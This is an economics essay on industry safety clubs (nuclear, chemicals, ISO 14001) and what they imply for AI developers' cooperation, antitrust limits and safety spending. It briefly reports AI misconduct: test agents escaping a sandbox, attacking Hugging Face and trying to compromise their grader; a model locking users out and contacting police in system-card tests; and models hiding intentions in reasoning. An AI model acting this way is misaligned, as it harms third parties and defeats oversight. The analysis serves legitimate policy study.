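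Stricter rules can put companies off joining. *Government Clubs*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes this tension in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In Nash's summary, the government programmes that offer the most relief from regulation tend to have the fewest members, partly because of how they are designed. A safety club with excellent standards might do less good than a mediocre one if it has far fewer members.

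### Nuclear power: inspection with a regulator behind it

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect each American nuclear plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other operators, who know what a well-run plant looks like and may take ideas home. INPO grades the plants and shows the operators' chief executives how they compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers whose companies could suffer for its mistakes. INPO doesn't publish the grades, which makes it easier for staff to admit problems but prevents people living near a plant from checking its grade.

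The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. This helps discourage members from shirking, because an operator that ignores a bad inspection can expect to pay more even if the public never hears about the inspection.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, provides a much stronger threat. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered the plant to shut down. A plant that can't operate earns nothing, so INPO doesn't have to make this threat often.

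Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO in 1994, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He may well be right, but the effect is hard to measure. Every American operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Serious accidents are also too rare for a count of them to show whether the risk has fallen. The evidence that INPO works comes mainly from its design and from people who watched it closely.

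King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out that INPO had some unusual advantages. It had few members, and regulation limited the economic competition between them, so an operator could help another run its reactor more safely with little risk of losing customers to it.

### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

The chemical industry started Responsible Care because its reputation was declining. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavourable one rose from 40% to 58%. The industry's trade association made participation a condition of membership. The program's six codes set out more than 100 management practices, from preparing for emergencies to preventing pollution.

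The codes didn't specify how much pollution a company had to prevent. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning its production or using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, without an outside audit. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

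King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they expected for its size and type of production.

The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and more polluting than similar companies. After 1990, they reduced their emissions more slowly relative to their sectors than non-members did. In a stricter analysis of changes within each company, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That analysis depends on the few companies that joined late or left early, so it is not very informative about the original members. Neither analysis provides evidence that membership helped companies reduce emissions.

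Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that looked only at its own members could have claimed success. King and Lenox suggest that membership may instead have acted as a smokescreen that protected poor performers from outside pressure. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly, and so appeared to pollute more at the start.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study and King and Lenox's as evidence that such programmes can lead members to pollute more than they otherwise would.

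Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. The accidents that companies must report to the US workplace safety agency kill at least one person or put three in hospital, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

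The difference makes sense if members cared mostly about their shared reputation. An explosion that kills a worker makes the news and frightens investors in other companies, while a steady release of solvent usually does neither. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish run out of fish, but chemical companies suffer from pollution only if people blame them for it, so an association can try to influence the blame instead of reducing the pollution.

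In 2005 Responsible Care began to require certification by outsiders, which critics had wanted for years. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 member and non-member facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study may have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an audit will fix a weak programme.

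### ISO 14001: an audited label

ISO 14001 is an environmental standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) introduced in 1996. A certified facility has to review its environmental practices, decide who is responsible for them and have a plan for correcting problems, but the standard doesn't limit pollution directly. Companies can declare for themselves that they meet the standard, though ISO strongly encourages them to have an outsider certify that they do. Certified facilities face an audit every year.

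Setting up such a system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. In return, a company got a label that regulators and business customers recognised. Ford, for instance, required its suppliers to be certified, so the label was worth far more to some of them than good publicity.

Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had certificates by the end of 2001. Certified facilities spent 11.4% of 2000 and 2001 in violation of air pollution rules, and the others spent 12.5%. After adjusting for other differences between the facilities, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification had cut the time in violation by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

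Most of this estimate comes from the adjustments, since the two groups differed by only about 1 point before them. If the estimate is right, certified facilities would have spent about 19% of the time in violation without the programme, much more than other facilities did. That is possible, because facilities with middling records were the most likely to join. The margin of error is also wide, at about 1 to 14 points.

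In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski stress that companies decide whether to follow the rules after they have joined, so monitoring matters. They think outside audits explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. Their analyses also found that ISO 14001 members polluted less on average. But the 2005 study had no comparable group of members without audits, so it couldn't show that the audits were responsible; paying managers to look for violations might have been enough.

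Other voluntary programmes have mixed records. King and Lenox mention film ratings, which the American film industry's trade association leaves to an independent board. Potoski and Prakash cite one federal programme after which releases of the targeted chemicals fell significantly. They also cite another in which electric utilities promised to reduce their carbon dioxide emissions but cut them no more than utilities that had made no such promise.

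### Why members are hard to compare with non-members

Each of these studies has to account for selection, the possibility that companies that join already differ from those that don't. Suppose dirty plants join a programme that cuts their emissions from 100 to 80 units each, while clean plants stay out and emit 60 each. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the programme increases pollution. If the clean plants had joined instead, the programme would have appeared to reduce pollution even if it had no effect.

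Looking at changes instead of levels only partly helps, because a plant that has a spill one year will probably look better the next whether or not it joins an association. King and Lenox allowed for this by taking each company's earlier emissions into account.

Another remedy is to find what economists call an instrument, something that pushes companies to join but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used regulatory pressure over pollution to study accidents. The method fails if that pressure also leads companies to make their plants safer, which seems plausible. Potoski and Prakash used the amount a facility pollutes, on the grounds that air pollution rules mostly specify equipment and reporting, not quantities. But a big polluter may have more equipment and so more rules to break. Their result held when they dropped this assumption, but it then depended on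 an assumption about the statistical distribution of everything they hadn't measured.

Selection will be an even bigger problem in studies of AI developers. The developers most willing to accept inspections may already have been the most careful, and there are too few leading companies to compare members with a large group of similar non-members. Researchers would learn more by recording the same kinds of failure at each developer, in the same way, for several years before it joins a safety association and after it joins.

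### What the programmes had behind them

| | INPO | Responsible Care, before 2005 | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks members** | Inspectors, including staff from other operators, with the NRC able to check too | Members assess themselves | Outside auditors, for certified facilities |
| **Cost of failing or leaving** | Dearer insurance and attention from the NRC | Loss of membership in theory, but no expulsions by 2000 | Loss of the certificate, and of customers who require it |
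| **Regulator in the background** | Licenses plants and can shut them | Enforces pollution and safety law, but not the codes | Enforces pollution law, but not the standard |
| **How visible failures are** | Serious accidents are rare and very visible | Explosions are visible, but routine pollution much less so | Official records show violations, though few people read them |
| **Evidence of effect** | Favourable, with no comparison group | No benefit for emissions, some for accidents | Better compliance, with a wide margin of error |

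Three programmes can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially because INPO had nearly all of them at once. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs explicit penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it. The ISO 14001 results suggest that the penalties needn't be severe. Potoski and Prakash found no mechanism, apart from the yearly audit, for punishing a certified facility that broke the standard's rules.

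American antitrust law often limits the penalties that an association can impose on its members, because a group of competitors that can punish a company for poor safety could also punish it for low prices. INPO gets around this partly by leaving the heaviest penalties to the NRC and the insurer.

### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

Leading AI developers, like nuclear operators, are few enough that their chief executives could all meet in one room. They probably also share a reputation. Few voters or lawmakers could explain how one company's safeguards differ from another's, and a serious accident could lead to new rules for every developer. After Three Mile Island, American regulators approved no new nuclear plants for decades. It is harder to estimate how much one developer's accident would cost the others than it is in chemicals, because some leading developers are private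 companies with no daily share price.

The clearest difference between AI and nuclear power is competition. An AI developer that shows a competitor's inspectors how it works may give away its lead. Nuclear operators seldom had to worry about this. An AI association could use inspectors who don't work for any member, but it would lose the practical knowledge that visiting staff bring to INPO. It might have to pay independent experts very well and stop them from joining a developer for a year or two afterwards.

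Developers also lose little by leaving a safety association. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, can't revoke anybody's licence to sell a model, and the United States has no AI regulator with powers like the NRC's. California's new audits are voluntary. If developers had to buy insurance, an insurer, particularly a mutual one like the one in nuclear power, could make leaving more expensive.

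Large customers such as banks and hospitals could make certification very valuable without waiting for a new law. They could refuse to buy uncertified models, much as Ford required certification from its suppliers. But they would mainly ask for the protections they need themselves, so certification might do little for bystanders.

Some AI failures are much more visible than others. A chatbot that gives absurd advice can become famous in a day. But when a criminal uses a model to write a convincing fraud, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was. If developers respond as chemical companies seem to have done, an association will do more to prevent embarrassing accidents than to prevent harm that outsiders can't trace.

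Better public records would reduce this gap. Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because federal law made plants report their toxic emissions every year, and King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. For AI, the reports would need to cover near misses, such as a dangerous request that got past a model's safeguards before staff noticed, as well as actual harm. Otherwise an association might have no reliable sign of a member's carelessness until after a disaster, which is when the nuclear and chemical industries formed their associations.

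## What AI developers share, sell and withhold

AI developers, unlike the nuclear and chemical industries, formed their safety association before a disaster. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Three years later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and data. By then developers were giving some of their safety work to everyone, sharing some only with other Forum members, selling some to chosen customers and withholding the rest.

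### What anyone can use

Developers publish a good deal of safety research. Anthropic has explained how it trains models to follow a written list of principles, and OpenAI has warned that punishing a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide them. Developers also release some testing tools for free. One is Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025 and which uses one model to probe another for bad behaviour.

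System cards, in which developers report how they tested a new model and what they found, are also open to all. Every developer can learn from a frank card, but it can bring bad publicity to the company that publishes it. In 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude 4 described tests in which users were doing something seriously wrong and the model had been told to take the initiative. The model sometimes locked the users out of their systems or emailed the press and police. Many news stories then attacked Claude, and some readers assumed Anthropic had wanted this behaviour, although the card called it concerning.

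OpenAI and Anthropic have also run their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

### What Forum members share with each other

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build or deploy leading models at scale. According to a 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page, it must also publicly acknowledge that such models are risky, have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and fund the Forum for at least three years. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a leading, or "frontier", model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The standard therefore rises as models improve. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board.

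In June 2026, when its director, Meserole (2026), testified to Congress, the Forum's six members were its four founders, Amazon and Meta. Neither SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, nor any Chinese developer was a member. Requiring members to have good safety processes reduces the risk of leaks, but it also excludes the developers who most need help with their safeguards.

All the members signed an agreement to exchange safety information in March 2025, though the sharing itself is voluntary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three kinds of information that it covers:

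- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards;
- attempts to break into models or manipulate them;
- dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons or acting without human control.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and had used them to make their models safer. It didn't say how much each member had shared. Felstead notes that the Forum has published very few details of how the exchange works. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a member that shares nothing still receives everything the others share. If it does, members can free-ride on one another even though the club keeps non-members out.

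Keeping a working jailbreak secret from the public is reasonable because publishing it would help attackers, but withholding it from another developer may leave that developer's model exposed. The Forum seems to recognise this, and said in the same update that it intended to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership. In a May 2026 brief, it called for clearer legal protections for companies that share information (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

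The Frontier Model Forum also publishes some of its members' knowledge. By September 2026 its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as security for AI agents and testing for biological risks. One brief deals with adversarial distillation, in which a company copies the abilities of a competitor's model by training its own model on the competitor's outputs. Preventing this could keep dangerous abilities away from careless developers, but it also protects the members' revenue.

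A more recent release shows how a club can publish part of its work and withhold the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker more ability, works for more kinds of task, and is easier to use and discover. Anyone can use the scale, while the jailbreaks can stay secret. The Forum is still checking whether different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

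### What selected customers can use

A model that finds security holes can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. Developers therefore offer some models with strong cyber abilities only to selected defenders, as OpenAI does through its Daybreak programme. A cinema keeps people out so that they will buy tickets. Developers must also keep out potential attackers to supply these models safely, so they would have to vet customers even if access were free.

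The customers who pay the most aren't always those whose access protects the most people. In a hypothetical example, access is worth $5 million to a bank and $1 million to a small consultancy. A group of volunteers could use it to fix a free program that thousands of companies use, preventing $100 million in losses, but they can't pay. Each new customer adds a 1% chance that an attacker gets in and does $300 million of damage, an expected cost of $3 million.

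The best choice would be to admit the bank and the volunteers and refuse the consultancy. But if the developer cares only about profit and would have to pay for only a tenth of any damage, it will admit the bank and the consultancy, and turn the volunteers away unless somebody sponsors them. A government that wants these programmes to protect the public could fund access for people who maintain widely used software, and make developers liable for more of the damage if an attacker gets in.

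### Why developers might share safety methods but underinvest in them

Developers might share safety methods out of self-interest. Serious safety failures are rare, so a developer will struggle to win customers by proving that its model is less likely to cause one. It can more easily show that its model solves a problem that a competitor's model can't. And because developers share a reputation, one company's failure may hurt the others, so each gains by helping its competitors avoid accidents.

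Suppose an accident costs the developer responsible $200 million and each of its three competitors $100 million. A new method would reduce each developer's chance of an accident next year by 2 percentage points. The developer that invents it gains $4 million by using it, and another $6 million if the other three use it too, so it will give the method away. But the inventor will spend at most $10 million on inventing the method, even though it is worth $40 million to the four developers together.

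The result changes if customers can see the improvement. Suppose keeping the method secret would win the inventor $8 million in profit from its competitors. It would then gain $12 million by keeping the method and only $10 million by sharing it. It would be willing to spend slightly more on the research, but the total benefit to the four developers would fall from $40 million to $10 million. Only the inventor would have fewer accidents, and the $8 million it gained would be lost by its competitors.

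Developers are probably most willing to share methods for preventing rare accidents, and least willing to share improvements that customers notice. For example, a developer can easily advertise a model that no longer refuses harmless requests. But customers have little reason to pay extra to use a supplier that is less likely to cause a worldwide catastrophe, because each customer would bear only a tiny part of the loss and switching suppliers would barely change the risk.

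Developers also have a reason to keep safety research secret when it overlaps with capability research. For example, methods that help people check work they couldn't judge unaided can also help developers train models to do that work.

### Which explanation the evidence favours

The Forum's exchanges support the shared-reputation argument to some extent, because they focus on misuse and dangerous abilities, where one developer's failure could hurt the rest. But members might exchange jailbreaks just to save money on finding them. The only public evidence that the exchange works is the Forum's own account.

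Other evidence points to commercial secrecy. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. An unflattering comparison would matter much less if customers and lawmakers blamed every developer equally. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote a few months later that much of its safety work was unpublished. The reason may not be secrecy, since writing up research takes time and many results are minor.

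Buyers of self-driving cars already care a great deal about safety. A 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues found that one reason the companies developing these cars seldom share crash data is that they see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. AI developers may likewise become more secretive if their customers start choosing models for their safety.

Developers seem willing to warn each other about attacks, but more reluctant to publish research that might embarrass them or help a competitor. The shared-reputation argument explains these warnings fairly well, but it probably overstates how much research developers will give away, because each company also has its own reputation to protect.

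### How American competition law limits a safety club

Closed cooperation between developers also carries a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

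*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that uncertainty about antitrust rules discourages developers from working together. Most joint testing and information sharing might well survive a legal challenge, but a company may not want to pay for a lawsuit to settle the matter. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 exercise to public models for this reason. Each company also had a commercial reason not to show an unreleased model to a close competitor, so we can't tell from the exercise how much the law deterred them.

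A joint pause in development is the hardest case. Felstead's 2025 paper applies the Sherman Act to four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on certain models after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| Version | What developers do | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because they have made no agreement |
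| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | Considerable, because a court may see an agreement to restrict output |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure | Still a concern, but they could argue for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | They pause because a law or regulation tells them to | None under antitrust law |

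In the race models, teams lose nothing if they all slow down equally, which helps explain why developers might want an agreement to pause. But those models leave out users, who may lose from an agreement that delays better products. The Sherman Act exists largely to protect users. It also prevents developers from agreeing on a minimum price for their safest AI systems to pay for safety research, which would be one simple way to fund a club.

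Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the uncertainty. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple the loss. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so he would amend it to allow temporary, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers. Congress could also extend a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

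### Critics of an exemption

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a narrow antitrust waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies resisted the idea and asked whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request a ruse. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors.

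Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Ferguson and several other current and former officials who doubted that developers needed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Their statements answer Felstead's point about sharing information better than his point about pauses. Officials can reassure developers that exchanging jailbreaks is legal, but an agreement to delay new models is much closer to what a cartel does.

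The critics also identified a legal difficulty that would remain under the rule of reason. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of competition experts considered whether developers should receive special protection for agreeing to slow down. One of them pointed out that a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, arguably stops courts from weighing safety against lost competition. The engineers in that case had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that such bidding would endanger the public. If this reading is right, developers defending a pause would need to show that it helped competition, and showing that it prevented a disaster might not be enough.

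Most of the panel opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One member said industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another preferred regulation before release and thought developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

### Changes to the law during 2026

The agencies were already rewriting their guidelines on cooperation between competitors by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety. Even good guidance would offer limited protection, because it only describes how the agencies intend to enforce the law. Mondaq notes that courts may find it persuasive, but private parties could still sue.

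Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would require a waiver. Whatever its merits, the case gives companies a reason to be careful about publicly calling for restraint, even if they have made no secret agreement.

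Congress has considered a narrower change, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. In September, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a report that lawmakers had put the proposal into the annual defence bill. The proposal would cover much of what the Forum's members already exchange, but not an agreement to pause. OpenAI said it didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according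 to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The law also makes it harder to keep a safety club together, because a benefit valuable enough to stop members from leaving may put excluded competitors at a disadvantage. Mondaq advises companies planning a joint safety project to consider this effect on competitors. Publishing the results would reduce the legal risk but also remove the reason to pay for membership.

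### Who benefited from the responses to the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach harmed a company that had no part in the test that caused it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that many agents escaped from their restricted environment while OpenAI was testing its models. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure and also tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI chose the precautions for the test and stood to gain from the results, but Hugging Face suffered part of the damage. A club good would have done little to protect Hugging Face, which wasn't OpenAI's customer in the test or a member of the Forum.

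OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published reports on the breach. OpenAI paused some training and slowed its wider development work. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators such as METR permanent, employee-like access to AI companies, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, supported the idea. Later that month, several developers signed a White House accord on safety controls. Participants can keep very little of the benefit of these measures for themselves:

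| Response | What non-participants receive | What participants can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | The lessons of the breach | Only details left out of the reports |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Lower risk during the pause and, for competitors, time to catch up | Almost nothing |
| Outside evaluators | Lower risk, if developers fix the problems found | The evaluators' time, unpublished findings and any extra trust from customers |
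| White House accord | Lower risk, if signatories keep their promises | The right to say they signed |

A pause is particularly hard to sustain because it also lets competitors try to win the paused developer's customers. OpenAI had a private reason to stop after losing control of its agents, since another escape could have been very expensive for it. A developer that hadn't yet had an accident would have less reason to pause.

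The evaluators' time is a private good, but their findings could be made public, shared secretly among a few developers or owned by one company, depending on their contracts. An evaluator working for several developers could also warn one about a danger found at another. If the developers had promised to pause after such warnings, the arrangement would start to resemble the mutual auditor in Felstead's third version.

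Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the four layers of control that the White House accord asks for. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, outside auditors check it independently, and an independent board committee reviews the audits and ensures the company fixes any problems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditors and form the internal teams by the end of the year. They will set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

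The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that signs but doesn't do the work risks little more than criticism. None of the terms Baker Botts lists gives signatories legal protection or access to a market closed to others. Signing may have helped the industry avoid stricter laws, since the administration has preferred self-policing to sweeping legislation, but companies that didn't sign avoid those laws too.

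The Paris Call, an international agreement from November, has similar limits. Developers promise to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut down their models. Test results that aren't sensitive would go into a public directory, which would be useful to every developer and customer. Seven companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked enforcement power.

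Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a standards body that could become a stronger club. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body would decide who was qualified to audit models and how voluntary safety promises should work in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

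Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business, and a government agency oversees it. The planned AI body would start without government oversight, so its approval would be valuable mainly if large customers required it. It would also write guidelines for reporting accidents. A company in Hugging Face's position would benefit most from a guideline that made developers warn the targets of an escaped system as quickly as they warned each other.

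## Safety spending and what users say they want

Most of the models so far predict that developers will spend too little on safety, at least when it protects people who aren't their customers. Checking this prediction requires knowing how much spending would be best and how much developers, governments and donors actually spend, and nobody knows either figure well.

### Jones's calculation

The economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to estimate the first number in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starting from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's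 GDP per person.

In his model, a society divides its income $y$ between consumption $c$ and safety spending $x$ for $T$ years. At the end of that time, everyone dies with probability $\delta(x)$. Society chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V, \qquad c + x = y$$

where $u$ is the value of consumption, $V$ is the value of the rest of people's lives and $\beta$ discounts the future. It should keep spending until

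$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

so that the last dollar is worth as much in survival as it would have been in consumption. Jones treats society as a single decision-maker, so everyone's benefit counts, as in Samuelson's condition.

He assumes that the risk falls with spending according to

$$\delta(x) = \delta_0\left(1 - \varphi + \varphi e^{-\alpha x}\right)$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\varphi$ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and $\alpha$ is how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The period is ten years, and future generations are given no weight. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

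| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend can fall as spending becomes more effective, because society gets most of the available safety sooner and can then stop. Jones also tried 10 million combinations of assumptions, with risks of up to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the combinations and zero in a third, mainly those with low risk and ineffective spending. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

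### Why the percentages look too high

These results don't seem to follow from Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income, or $88,000 using his figure of $56,000 for yearly consumption. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

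Counting all ten years makes safety ten times as expensive. At a 1% risk, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best level of spending is zero. The best level rises to 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Valuing one future generation would justify spending about 5% of GDP even at a 1% risk. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeats that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP without valuing future generations, but this requires either a much higher risk than his baseline or more effective spending.

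Some AI researchers think the risk is much higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them, in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But these estimates weren't limited to the next decade, and expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting its consequences.

The assumption about effectiveness is even harder to check, since no society has spent close to a year's GDP on AI safety. It probably also understates what the first few billion dollars could do. Suppose a few well-chosen measures cost 0.1% of GDP for ten years and cut a 1% risk by a tenth. Each person would pay about $560 in total for protection worth $10,000. If cheap measures like these exist, the case for spending more than we do now is much stronger and doesn't depend on a figure like 15.8%.

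Other economists and philosophers think current spending is too low. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to reduce catastrophic risks, without appealing to the distant future. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that, in their baseline, society should develop AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. They call the underinvestment in safety "colossal" because spending is close to zero percent of GDP.

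### What developers, governments and donors spend

Developers don't report safety spending in any standard form, and it would be hard to define. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales. Delaying a model for safety reasons can cost a developer far more than its safety team does, but the lost revenue isn't recorded as an expense. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns.

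The same article reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. If 5% of that spending went to safety, it would be about $450 million in six months. The 5% is only an assumption about a typical leading developer, taken from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Gan also reports that one such developer uses at least 73% of its computing budget for something other than serving customers, but that share includes research that makes models more powerful, so it is weak evidence of how much goes to safety.

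A pledge of computing power can also be smaller than it sounds. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence over the next four years. If its total computing power doubled every year and safety got a fifth of the 2023 amount each year, safety's share over the four years would be only about 5%.

Anthropic may have more reason than most companies to pay for protection that earns it nothing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated mission of responsible AI development. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. On his reading, it will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but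 slow down only if the whole industry does, which is much what the public good model would predict.

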